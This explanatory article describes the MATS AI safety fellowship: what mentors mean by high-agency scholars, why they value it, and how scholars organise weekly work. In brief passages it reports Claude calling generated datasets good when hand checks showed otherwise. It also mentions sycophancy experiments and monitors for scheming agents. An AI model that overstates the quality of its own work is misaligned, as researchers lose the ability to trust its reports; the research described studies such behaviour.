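# High agency in AI safety scholars: what research mentors ask for, and why

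## What do mentors mean by a high-agency scholar?

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time research fellowship in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. It pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The programme now calls its participants fellows, but its name still includes the older word, scholar, and many mentors still use it in writing.

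When mentors say what kind of scholar they want, they tend to describe someone who needs little supervision. A common shorthand for this is "high agency", the habit of working out what a project needs and getting it done without being told, including by getting help from others. The phrase is vague and easy to misread, but knowing who does what at MATS makes it clearer.

### The programme

A MATS cohort lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Most scholars work in Berkeley, and a smaller group works in London. MATS pays a stipend and covers housing, meals, travel and computing. In 2026 the programme moved from two cohorts a year to three, and MATS (2026) scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December.

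In summer 2023, 15 mentors took on 60 scholars, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 scholars and 100 mentors, its largest cohort to date. The ratio would fall from four scholars per mentor to 1.2, but several mentors often share a project, so this doesn't mean each scholar will get three times the attention.

MATS selects about 4–7% of applicants. "Early-career" here means early in safety research. Some scholars are undergraduates, and others are senior engineers or policymakers changing fields. In the 2023 cohort, 30% were students and 13% already had a PhD.

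Each scholar joins a stream, a group that works with one mentor or a team of mentors on a shared research area. Partway through, scholars submit a Research Plan, which MATS (2025) says should include a threat model (the particular way AI might do harm), a theory of change (how the research would make that harm less likely) and a plan of work. At the end, scholars present a poster at a symposium. Many projects later become papers. When it opened applications for winter 2027, MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, and reported that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Scholars can also apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80% of those who apply get it.

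The scholar writes the code or the proofs, runs the experiments and makes sense of the results. The mentor meets the scholar for at least an hour a week and answers messages on Slack in between. A research manager, who works for MATS, helps with planning, obstacles and progress. In its job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for someone who can draw out and solve blockers, give scholars structure and accountability, and put them in touch with experts. Research managers are a little less like bosses than their title suggests. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, one scholar from the January to March 2026 cohort suggests thinking of them as "life coaches with specialisations in research".

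MATS asks scholars to work 40 hours a week, so a weekly hour with the mentor is 2.5% of their time, or 12 hours out of 480 over 12 weeks. One Google DeepMind mentor on MATS's empirical track plans on 30 minutes to an hour a week, which could put the share as low as 1.25%. At the Alignment Research Center, a small group doing mathematical work on neural networks, two or three hours a week is not unusual, and three hours would be 7.5%. Scholars and mentors also talk on Slack. But even with three hours of meetings, scholars spend more than 90% of the week working outside them, deciding many times a day which bug to investigate, which experiment to run and whether a surprising result is real.

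### Four behaviours

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has mentored at MATS, has described good decisions of this kind in unusual detail. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) lists what strong collaborators do on experimental projects with language models. The list covers more than agency, and Perez warns that parts of it are a very high bar. Four of the behaviours on it, which other mentors also describe, make up most of what people mean by a high-agency scholar.

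The broadest is owning the project, which means taking responsibility for its result as well as the assigned tasks. If the experiments are running smoothly but the question they answer no longer looks like the important one, someone who only completes tasks will keep running them. Perez wants the scholar to notice the problem and act on it, for instance by writing up the options or calling a meeting.

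High agency also includes unblocking oneself, or removing whatever has stopped progress. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a scholar describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce datasets for experiments. Claude would report that a dataset was good, but when the scholar checked by hand, the examples often showed the intended trait only weakly or talked about it without displaying it. The scholar found this problem without needing a mentor to point it out, and made a script for displaying the files so that it was easier to keep checking.

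Scholars also propose next steps. Perez asks them to follow any set of results with a prioritized list of what to run next, partly because the person who has looked hardest at the results often knows best what is worth trying. For example, a scholar might show a plot in which a monitoring system misses a third of attacks, then suggest checking whether the missed attacks have something in common before trying a larger model. When this goes really well, the mentor only needs to give "a thumbs up" and some minor feedback in the weekly meeting. Between meetings, the scholar decides what to do and should make choices the mentor would endorse on hearing of them later.

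The last of the four is finding collaborators, meaning people who know or have something the project lacks. The same War Mode scholar credits casual talk with other scholars at dinner for avoiding two dead ends, both good ideas that other people were already working on but had not yet made public. Scholars could also find useful unpublished datasets this way, through a friend of someone at the table.

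### What agency is not

Mentors mostly expect high-agency scholars to seek help as well as work independently. Perez treats noticing that one is going slowly and "quickly and shamelessly asking for help" as part of speed. *Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026) describes the scholars who thrive as able to work independently "while seeking feedback strategically". Some streams have scholars work in teams, and David Lindner of Google DeepMind tells applicants in a MATS profile to expect teams of two or three. The shard theory stream has the strictest wording, saying that scholars "should mostly figure things out on their own outside of meetings", but its mentors also invite scholars to write at any time if they need guidance. This probably means that scholars should try something before asking, and perhaps that the mentor need not be the first person they ask.

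Agency also doesn't require choosing one's own topic. Lindner says that scholars should not expect to work on their own research idea. They choose from a list, and are then expected to run experiments and settle low-level details fairly independently. MATS notes that a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks sets the project direction and leaves scholars "significant tactical freedom". In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, scholars get about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and the organisers then match people to projects.

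The clearest case is Mary Phuong, another Google DeepMind researcher, who proposes about five projects for scholars to choose from, is open to well-argued ideas of their own, and then expects the scholar to "fully own the project". Scholars can be responsible for answering a question they didn't pick, and in many streams their ownership begins only once the question is largely settled. One exception was the War Mode scholar's team, which spent about five of its 12 weeks under the mentors Alex Turner and Alex Cloud exploring ideas before committing to one. The scholar's impression was that most teams take two weeks at most.

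People also confuse agency with long hours, understandably, because at MATS the same people often show both. *The serious people are in War Mode* puts the usual weekday at 10 to 12 hours, with more work at the weekend, though this is one person's estimate of colleagues' hours. The formal commitment is 40 hours a week, and MATS will accept 20 in exceptional cases.

Hours measure effort, though, and agency has more to do with where the effort goes. The War Mode scholar admits as much, recalling the "soul-crushing" discovery, at a weekly meeting, that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. Working another four hours that day would not have helped, but asking that morning whether the experiment could work might have. A commenter under the post suspects that people who spend too long in that mode find it harder to judge whether they are working on the right thing. If so, very long hours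 could even reduce agency, though nobody in the thread offers data.

### Advisor and manager

A scholar who behaves in these ways frees the mentor to act as an advisor rather than a manager. An advisor comments on decisions the scholar has made or is about to make, while a manager makes more of the decisions, assigns the tasks and checks that they get done.

Suppose a scholar has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The probe works on one dataset and fails on another. A manager might tell the scholar to retrain it on both datasets by Wednesday, and then check the result. An advisor would ask why the scholar thinks it failed and what they plan to do next, and might mention that the second dataset looks badly labelled. The scholar could then check the labels, or explain why they are fine and do something else. The advisor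 may well know more than the manager, but leaves the scholar to work out the next step.

Phuong mostly advises her scholars. In her MATS profile she calls herself "pretty hands-off" and expects scholars to update or consult her as needed; elsewhere she asks them to treat her suggestions as "advice, not orders". Other mentors make more of the decisions themselves. In the Anthropic stream, each project's primary mentor is the main decision-maker on key milestones. Lindner runs the 12 weeks as a series of fast sprints with regular deadlines. Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability techniques (methods for working out what happens inside a model), enjoys being "pretty involved in projects".

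MATS treats this spread as intentional and says openly that mentors differ in how directive they are, so "high agency" can't mean exactly the same conduct everywhere. A scholar who quietly changes the evaluation metric may be doing what one mentor hoped for and annoying another. The minimum expectation doesn't seem to vary much. MATS advises people to think again about applying if they mainly want "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers", and even the more directive mentors expect scholars to handle the details of an experiment.

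Ryan Kidd, now one of MATS's two executive directors, gave the best-known short version of this in 2023. Constellation had announced a rival programme, the Astra Fellowship, on the online forum LessWrong, and an applicant asked in the comments how to choose between the two. Kidd replied that MATS aims to develop scholars into future "research leads", and told the applicant to "think accelerated PhD-style program rather than a traditional internship". He promised significant opportunities for scholars to own their projects, but added that the extent of this varies between mentors.

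The comparison explains the contrast between advisor and manager in terms most graduates know. An intern typically does part of an employer's work under a supervisor who checks it, while a doctoral student has an advisor and is supposed to finish able to run research without one. Kidd was recommending a programme to a possible applicant, so the remark is better evidence of what MATS intends than of what any given scholar gets. The words in brackets also matter a great deal, because a scholar in a stream with assigned projects and weekly milestones may find the internship comparison closer to daily life, at least at first.

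Mentors don't expect scholars to be fully high-agency in the first week. MATS says scholars and mentors develop research directions together, "with increasing independence throughout the program". In the early weeks, scholars are usually still scoping the project with their mentor and learning how that mentor likes to work and what counts as good progress on a problem with no set answer. By the extension phase, MATS expects them to pursue their research "with high autonomy".

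About three-quarters of scholars continue into the extension, and MATS estimates that it makes up some 60% of all the time scholars spend in the programme. It lasted four months in 2023, when Kidd made the comparison. It now lasts 6 to 12 months, which brings the programme somewhat closer to a very short PhD.

Greater autonomy for scholars hasn't meant less contact with staff. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that research managers became more involved in scholars' projects during the extension that followed the winter 2023–24 cohort, with weekly meetings and help on conference papers.

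The longer period also fits Perez's account of how people come to meet the criteria. Perez thinks most people can reach a good or great standard with 6 to 18 months of trying, and that deliberate practice matters more than raw talent for many of the criteria. Perez also admits to being bad at some of them six months into doing research and meeting others only after five years. If that is roughly right, a 12-week programme is too short for most newcomers to meet all the criteria, and a mentor in week three is looking for signs that a scholar has started to develop these skills.

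## Why do mentors value agency, and do they rank it first?

Mentors and MATS staff give four main reasons for wanting high-agency scholars: mentors have very little time, the scholar sees the results first and in the most detail, people learn to make good research decisions by making a lot of them, and the organisations that hire scholars afterwards don't have enough supervisors. Each reason has some merit, but they are better reasons for wanting independence in everyday decisions than for ranking agency above every other quality. Most mentors who have published their criteria rank something else first.

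### Mentors are short of time

In an interview with Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Ryan Kidd called mentorship "the main bottleneck in AI safety". If a scholar brings a broken training script to the weekly meeting, the hour is spent on the script instead of on what the results mean. A scholar who has already found help with the script frees the mentor's time for discussing the results.

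Akash, a contractor for the programme, heard much the same from seven current and former mentors, whose views on the 2022 cohorts appear in *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*. They said the most promising scholars often saved them time by finding another scholar, or a researcher elsewhere in Berkeley, who could help. Many other scholars wasted a lot of time trying to work everything out alone.

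Plenty of people would like to mentor, though. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor for a single summer cohort, and that MATS turned most of them away. He counts at least a hundred rejected mentors who were good enough, and passes their names to other programmes. But a scholar still can't get more of one particular mentor's week, because that mentor usually has a research job as well.

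The time argument explains why mentors want scholars who need little supervision, but someone who works through a written list of tasks also needs little supervision, provided the list is right. Mentors need another reason to want the scholar to write the list.

### The scholar sees the results first

One reason mentors value agency is that scholars are close to the results, which is partly why Perez asks them to propose next steps. *Tips for empirical alignment research* describes a strong collaborator as someone who comes to the weekly meeting having tried good ideas that Perez hadn't thought of.

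Suppose a model fails a safety test 30% of the time. The mentor has seen only that figure on a chart, but the scholar has read 200 of the transcripts and knows that a third of the "failures" are harmless answers that the grading script couldn't parse. Only the scholar is in a position to see that the next step is to fix the script. If the mentor had set the week's tasks in advance, the list would soon have been wrong, because it wouldn't have included this fix.

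This is probably the most convincing of the four reasons for day-to-day decisions, but it doesn't extend to choosing the research question. A newcomer can't learn from transcripts what other groups have already tried, or which results would change how a company tests its models. Perez advises junior researchers to take a senior person's guidance on the general direction and to explore ideas within it, such as which methods seem likely to work best.

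### Deciding is how people learn to decide

Research taste, the judgment about which questions and experiments are worth the time, is hard to teach. Kidd told Haimes that he had read a lot about how to build it and had found no solid teaching method. He recommends "more reps", in which scholars come up with a hypothesis, test it, see whether it is right and work out why. Scholars who propose next steps to Perez get the same kind of practice, because collaborators can then criticise their thinking about which experiments to run, as well as the results.

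In a 2024 report on what AI safety teams needed, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS described a similar path, in which experimental researchers develop taste by running many experiments while following the wider discussion in the field. They warned that this isn't guaranteed to work, and that some people may never lead a team.

All of these accounts involve correction as well as practice. Haimes said in the same conversation that part of a supervisor's job is to stop the learner from falling into bad habits. Akash's mentors disagreed about how people develop good models of AI safety, meaning a clear picture of what could go wrong and what would help. Some thought it took a lot of time thinking about the problem for oneself. Others thought it took conversations with people who already had such models, and one said the best way was to work closely with a mentor who did. If that mentor is right,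 a scholar left to make every decision alone is missing something important. Kidd and Perez speak from long experience, but neither compares scholars who made more of their own decisions with scholars who made fewer.

### Employers are short of supervisors

Agency also matters after the programme. In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical organisations said they lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of mentoring drops, so even organisations with money to spend look for people who need little supervision and can contribute right away.

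Employers also complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who "execute well only under close supervision". Both kinds of scholar can finish with a good paper, and the difference may only show when the mentor stops suggesting what to do next. This complicates the argument, because employers struggle to see the quality that scholars are supposed to be developing for them.

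Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Employers also suggested that each mentor write a structured evaluation covering independence, taste, speed and communication. They already trust a reference from a researcher they know more than credentials, interviews or even publications, so a mentor who can honestly say "this person didn't need me much" helps the scholar get hired.

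Teichman's interviews are better evidence for the general picture than for any particular detail. MATS chose the organisations using its own understanding of the field, and it presents a synthesis of impressions without counting how many people said what. Few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The shortage of supervisors wasn't universal, since some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but internal headcount limits prevented it.

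Kidd gave a similar account of hiring in January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that when an organisation has grown quickly, the main question about a new person is whether they are good enough "to warrant the extra management overhead". He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. But he also said that such teams need people who can soon manage others, which takes more than independence. Teichman's employers, too, typically solve the problem by hiring experienced researchers who can set an agenda. A scholar who needs little supervision is still junior, and agency alone probably won't make up for their lack of experience.

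Some employers are wary of the more strong-willed kind of agency. In the 2024 interviews, several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision and taste seemed worse at things like compromise. Vision was useful in the jobs they were filling, but compromise was required, so they looked mainly for people with good soft skills.

### What mentors put first

Akash's write-up of the mentor interviews has five headings. Endurance, happiness and perseverance come first, and "hustle + resourcefulness" comes second. After those come strong models of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and language models, and the ability to communicate research. Resourcefulness is the closest to agency. It covers what a scholar does when stuck, such as reading related work, emailing people or finding a relevant Discord server. Akash also includes asking for help.

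Akash doesn't say the numbering is a ranking, though mentors often included points about motivation, mental health and social skills in the top three things they mentioned. The top two headings also overlap, because mentors said many scholars got discouraged when one or two directions didn't work out, and a scholar who gives up at that point won't email anyone for help.

One reader objected that mentors might be uncomfortable saying the better scholars were simply smarter. Akash had listened for polite versions of this, such as "better judgment" or "better research taste", and rarely heard them. Another commenter, who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years, would nearly always hire someone at the 90th percentile on two or three of the listed skills over someone with a world-class mathematics olympiad record who was no higher than the 70th percentile on those skills.

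That commenter, however, was assuming that all the candidates could get above-average grades in a science or engineering degree at a good university. The interviews probably had a similar baseline, because Akash asked what made the most promising scholars stand out, and the mentors were comparing people who had already got into MATS. If nearly all of these scholars were clever and could code, mentors wouldn't remember the best ones for those abilities.

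Perez is the only one of these mentors who assigns weights, giving 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, 20% to driving the project's direction, and 5% each to communication and everything else. Quite a few of the items under each heading describe agency, even though the weights appear to put execution ahead of it by more than three to one.

| What Perez looks for | Weight | Items that amount to agency |
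|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Noticing slow progress and asking for help |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Choosing good next steps between meetings; diagnosing and fixing failures |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Working well with an hour of meetings a week; proposing next week's priorities; asking when unsure |
| High-level direction | 10% | Noticing that the team is lost and organising a way out; trying a new idea without asking first |
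| Communicating ideas | 5% | None |
| Other | 5% | Finding collaborators; improving things unprompted |

Direction and "getting things to work" add up to 45%, but that overstates agency's share, because "getting things to work" includes plain technical skill. Perez doesn't weight the individual items, so there is no way to calculate an exact share. Implementation speed, the largest block, involves the least agency. It is mostly about coding up a well-scoped idea by the next day, running many experiments, keeping each one small, and knowing when messy code has started to slow the project down. A scholar could excel at nearly all of that while somebody else chose every idea.

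Perez gives execution even more weight with junior collaborators, because Perez has often scoped the project and is setting the direction. The weights cover experimental projects but not interpretability. For a new scholar on those experimental projects, agency mainly means getting unstuck and choosing sensible next steps, while initiative about the direction of the research matters more later.

The 2026 stream descriptions fit this fairly well. The mentors in MATS's *Google DeepMind* stream first ask for people who plan to dedicate their careers to making advanced AI go well. They then list five technical skills: coding, training and running models, research ability, knowledge of the field and communication. Scholars need basic competence in all five and should be excellent, or improving fast, in some. Independence comes after these, under "working style", next to being a good teammate.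 The mentors don't say how much each item counts, but they limit independence. Scholars handle the low-level details and generate ideas that fit the project plan, but they commit to the team's direction once the team has settled it.

The mentors in MATS's *Anthropic* stream give a much shorter description, asking only for "generally someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly," apart from a pointer to the rest of the description. Perez is one of them, so the emphasis on speed is unsurprising. Anyone running that many experiments with about an hour of mentoring a week has to make many decisions alone, but these mentors name speed rather than independence.

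Kidd sees the same preference across the programme, and commented in an online discussion that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about research execution, usually in machine learning. He considers this a good thing, but he was contrasting execution with knowledge of AI safety strategy, not with agency. His idea of execution is also broad. When Haimes passed on a friend's worry that the field was training "paralegals, not lawyers", Kidd answered that the experimental researchers he had in mind are "pretty empowered", with strong taste and hypotheses of their own, though they work within an existing approach.

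Not everyone in that discussion liked the trend. Kidd's critic, who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that treating MATS as a hiring pipeline creates pressure to produce line workers when the field also needs executives. Another MATS mentor had started choosing scholars who would be content to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce something visible, so a high-agency scholar in that stream might run no experiments.

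MATS's selection system has no separate category for agency either. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, applicants for empirical work in summer 2026 were scored 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. After the programme starts, mentors rate scholars on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. In two earlier cohorts, reviewers also scored applicants for "research independence", and these scores seemed to meaningfully predict the mentors' later ratings. This mildly supports the case for agency, but the samples were only 67 and 55 scholars, and all the application data together explained only 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings.

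Mentors may not separate these qualities sharply. In an overview of the same analysis, MATS (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four ratings, and suspects a halo effect, in which a scholar who impresses a mentor in one way gets high marks for everything. When mentors say that their best scholars had high agency, they may partly be describing their overall impression of those scholars.

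In its winter 2027 announcement, MATS invites "high-agency generalists" to apply to a new track for people who want to start organisations. Applicants for empirical research instead take one or two tests of research taste and technical implementation, according to the MATS application guide.

Kidd doesn't rank agency in either podcast when he talks about selection and hiring. When Haimes asked what distinguished the people who make it from those who don't, Kidd named conscientiousness, then hard work, then the persistence to keep failing and learn from it, though he admitted that he might be projecting a model he had already absorbed. His answer is close to endurance, which topped Akash's list three years and several hundred scholars earlier. On *The Cognitive Revolution*, Kidd mostly advised applicants on research output, technical skills and references.

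### AI agents are changing what mentors look for

Safety organisations strongly valued execution in 2024. After 31 interviews, yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas into new lines of research, Iterators run fast cycles of experiments within existing lines, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at the largest AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators most, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Many interviewees said something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors".

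In late 2025, Teichman's interviewees still preferred Iterators but didn't expect this to last. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems.

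Part of the reason is that coding agents help experienced people more. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. The Google DeepMind mentors now ask scholars to code quickly by "skilfully using AI", and also to check and understand its work. The War Mode scholar who read through Claude's datasets by hand was doing this kind of checking.

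This probably makes the 45% weight that Perez gave implementation speed in 2024 out of date. If an agent can implement a well-scoped idea overnight, speed separates scholars less than it did then. More of the difference will come from what they ask the agent to do and whether they notice when it has done something else. That should favour high-agency scholars, but only those with decent taste, since agents also make it very easy to run many pointless experiments.

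Forecasts differ on who benefits most. On *The Cognitive Revolution*, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would be the most sought-after type within a year or two, because agents would take over technical work and leave management as the bottleneck. Teichman's interviewees leaned toward Connectors. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, someone replying for MATS said that nobody had formally checked. The reply added that the three types still seemed sound, but that companies now wanted Iterators with "extreme research taste".

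## How does a scholar run a project with an hour of mentoring a week?

The scholar does it mostly by taking on preparation that the mentor would otherwise have to do. Before the weekly meeting, a well-organised scholar tells the mentor what happened, forms a view of what it means and lists what to do next.

*Tips for empirical alignment research* gives the fullest account of how to do this, in a set of default norms that Perez uses for most projects outside Anthropic. The norms are for junior collaborators, and someone with two or more papers as first or joint first author can work more independently. Anyone on a project can suggest a different arrangement.

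### Between meetings

Each project has its own Slack channel, where the whole team can follow its progress. After every full day of work, the scholar posts an update on what they did last and how it went, what they will do next, and any blockers, including doubts about the project as well as broken code.

Perez doesn't promise to answer, and can take up to a week to reply to a message. But even a quick skim of the updates can show that someone is doing unnecessary work, or is more stuck than Perez had realised. Without them, a scholar who took a wrong turn on Monday might not hear about it until Friday. Other people on the project can read the updates and reply too.

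Messages also need to make sense on their own, because Perez supervises many projects and often forgets the details of an experiment. If a scholar leaves out one or two facts about how they ran it, the result may be impossible to interpret, and Perez might not see the clarification for another 12 hours. "The new prompt gets 62%" is a poor message because it leaves out which model and prompt the scholar used, what the 62% measures, the number of examples and the score to beat.

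Perez likes experiments to finish within about 16 hours, so that a scholar can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day building the follow-up. Full-time scholars should probably meet their collaborators without Perez at least once a week to compare notes and get feedback.

### The weekly meeting

The scholar sets the agenda. Perez sometimes brings questions but by default doesn't. Writing the agenda can take as little as five minutes, or up to an hour if the scholar has plots to make. It should give each item a time limit and put the important items first, because groups tend to spend too long on whatever comes up early.

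Perez asks for results as plots or tables, preferably on slides, so that other people can spot things the scholar has missed. Chua and Hughes, both former MATS scholars, write in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* that they also include the exact prompt and the error bars, so that people can criticise the experiment as well as the conclusion. Chua's slides took one or two days to make at first and now take half a day. Chua thinks the time was well spent, because making the slides often exposed a missing control or a sample that was too small. A commenter under their post warns against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes. That seems right about fonts and colours, but finding a missing control is worth much more than five minutes.

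The scholar then presents a ranked list of next steps. Perez wants one because the others at the meeting can rank options more easily than they can invent them, especially as they know less about the project. A mentor can rank three steps using only a short description of each and some general judgment about research, whereas inventing a good one requires remembering what the scholar has tried, what data exist and how long everything takes. The list helps even when the scholar is unsure, because the others can correct a bad one.

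Ranking also gives the scholar practice at predicting the mentor. Perez thinks the main thing to take from close mentorship is a strong mental model of what the mentor would say, and a scholar who commits to an order can test that model each week. The agenda should end with specific questions, because "Are 400 examples enough?" will get a more useful answer than "What do you think?"

### A week in practice

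The week described below is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A scholar wants to know whether a language model abandons correct answers when a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). For a first test, the scholar and mentor have agreed to take 400 questions that the model answered correctly, have the user reply that the answer looks wrong, and count how often the model changes its answer.

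On Monday the scholar builds and runs the test, and the model changes 124 answers, or 31%. Chua and Hughes suggest a quick formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the proportion and N is the sample size. Here the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the result looks solid so far.

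On Tuesday the scholar adds a control in which the user doesn't object at all and only asks the model to give its final answer again. The scholar expects hardly any changes, but the model changes 108 answers, or 27%. That evening the scholar posts this update:

> Last: I'm testing whether our model drops correct answers when the user objects, on 400 trivia questions it got right once. It changes 31% of its answers when the user says the answer looks wrong. In a new control, where the user only asks for the final answer again, it still changes 27%. I expected under 5%. Both prompts and 20 examples are in the thread.  
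> Next: Read all 108 changed answers from the control, then draft follow-up experiments.  
> Blockers: Nothing is broken, but I no longer trust the 31%. Has anyone seen a model do this?

The two figures differ by 4 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so the objection may have no effect.

On Wednesday the scholar reads the changed answers and finds that many are about obscure facts, which the model may have got right by luck the first time. At the collaborators' meeting, someone suggests another explanation, that the model takes any second message as a hint that it made a mistake. On Thursday the scholar puts both results on one slide and adds three proposals.

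| Order | Next step | Hours | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask each question ten more times in fresh conversations | 2 | Whether the model knew the answers or had guessed some of them |
| 2 | Try five follow-up messages, from a neutral request to a firm objection | 5 | Whether the model reacts to disagreement or to any second message |
| 3 | Train the model to stand by correct answers, then retest it | 16 | Whether training reduces the problem |

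The first step takes the least time, and the other two depend on it, because if the model was guessing, they would mostly measure guesswork. Training comes last because it would take two days, and nobody yet knows whether there is a problem for it to fix.

At Friday's meeting the mentor reads the slide, agrees with the order and asks what the model does when its first answer is wrong and the user objects. The scholar hadn't thought of this. A model that never backed down would get a perfect score on the current test but would be hard to correct when it was wrong. They add the new case to the second step, and still have half an hour to discuss whether the project is about sycophancy or about models that are uncertain about their answers.

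Now suppose a scholar who codes just as well and works just as hard had run the same experiments but posted nothing and prepared nothing. The mentor last thought about the project a week ago, so they spend the first ten minutes recalling what the test was. The scholar reads out the two percentages, hunts for the prompt and asks what to do next. The mentor hasn't seen the obscure questions, so has to guess, and reasonably suggests training the model to stick to its answers. The scholar spends two days on this, and a week later they discover that the model lacked the knowledge to answer many of the questions.

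### Finding collaborators

Perez encourages scholars to organise whatever would help them, such as shared work sessions, discussion groups or standups (short meetings where people say what they are working on). Some teams in the Anthropic stream hold daily standups without their mentors. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that scholars in that cohort ran their own speed meetings and a career-planning workshop, and invited their own guest speakers.

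Scholars can find collaborators easily because they share an office, meals and housing. MATS also holds weekly lightning talks, where a scholar can describe a problem to many potential helpers at once. By the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, the median scholar could name five more people to approach about working together than at the start. Remote scholars reported smaller gains. These are rough estimates, and some scholars gave lower totals at the end than at the start, probably because they couldn't see their earlier answers.

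Some streams include collaboration by design. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has candidates do a two-week research sprint in pairs before he chooses whom to take. At the Alignment Research Center, a typical scholar spends about a quarter of the week working with other researchers or learning about their work, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page.

Discussion groups have had a more mixed reception. MATS ran seven weekly groups on AI safety strategy that winter. The median scholar went to four, and more than half would have preferred fewer. One scholar found it hard to spare about half a day for the reading and discussion as deadlines approached, though another liked meeting people they wouldn't otherwise have talked to. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in. A scholar starting one would probably do well to begin early in the programme and keep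 the reading short.

### How other mentors divide their time

Many scholars get more than an hour. In the same cohort, the median scholar said their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three. But in *what i like about mats and research management*, a London research manager describes a default of 30 minutes, spent entirely on the past week's research and the next week's tasks. Part of the research manager's job is to help scholars use that time well.

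Nanda offers each pair a 1.5-hour check-in every week and some support on Slack. He says a short meeting can be enough because research taste takes very little time to use. An experienced mentor may need only a minute to see that a project is heading for a dead end, or that a result has a duller explanation. Taste takes a long time to develop, because researchers find out slowly whether their choices were good. Scholars can rely on Nanda's while they develop their own, but they first have to show that they can work without much supervision. For the cohort that began in January 2026, he planned to put about 32 candidates through a five-week trial, ending in the sprint, and keep about eight.

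Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, expects scholars to take over more of the thinking. His autumn 2026 stream builds monitors, systems that watch AI agents for signs of scheming. Everyone works on the same project, so by default the whole group joins two 60-minute calls a week, and Hobbhahn answers Slack messages daily. Scholars get a lot of freedom over both the project's direction and daily decisions. He tells applicants on MATS's website that, in the best case, "you will understand the project better than me after a ...".

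According to MATS's *Apollo Research* page, scholars who did well ran many experiments in parallel and kept track of which next steps mattered most. Hobbhahn expects scholars to spend about 80% of their time on hands-on work and 20% on conceptual questions, so they would learn mostly by running experiments.

Perez's habits also appear elsewhere. In one summer 2026 stream on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm), the mentor and scholar spend the weekly hour on the scholar's research log and high-level guidance, and the mentor finds daily Slack updates "very useful". Theoretical work can need more conversation. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of trust in AI, offers each scholar an hour one-on-one and a two-hour group meeting every week.

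### One scholar's account

Boyd Kane, who also wrote about "War Mode", describes the scholar's side of this in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026). Kane and a teammate worked in Alex Turner and Alex Cloud's stream, where "the entire week revolved around Thursdays". On Thursday mornings the two scholars had just under an hour to show the week's experiments, discuss them and plan the next week. They kept one slide deck for the whole project, with the newest slides at the front, so they could easily go back to old results. Kane recommends using dozens of simple slides instead of a few crowded ones.

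The mentors were usually busy between Thursdays, but had some free time at odd moments. Kane advises answering a mentor's Slack message quickly, because the mentor is probably free right then and might give some feedback midweek.

Kane began by running experiments overnight, much as Perez suggests. Two graphics processors running for eight hours do as much computing as 32 running for half an hour, so Kane later switched to 32 and could see results the same morning. MATS paid for this from a budget of $1,000 per scholar per week, and the pair asked for $3,000 more over the programme.

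Checking the work was harder to speed up. Kane settled on running two copies of Claude at once, each on a separate experiment. With four, Kane couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise, so every experiment had a critical logical flaw. Even a single copy, asked to set up blind reviews of a dataset, often put the name of the hidden behaviour in the file name. Kane also repeated some mistakes, had to rerun otherwise sound experiments, and mildly regrets not keeping a log of the mistakes.

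This is one person's experience in an unusually sociable stream. Turner tells applicants the stream has some of the highest mentor investment at MATS, with a weekly team lunch as well as the meetings. Kane has also corrected the estimate that most scholars worked 10 to 12 hours a day, after most of the scholars Kane asked disagreed and said Kane worked longer hours than average.

### Who should report to the mentor?

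Program staff can also tell mentors how a project is going. In autumn 2023, MATS tried out research management with Perez's scholars. A staff member met each of them every week to ask about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then wrote up the answers in a report. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value" of one-to-one check-ins, and MATS extended the service to most of the next cohort.

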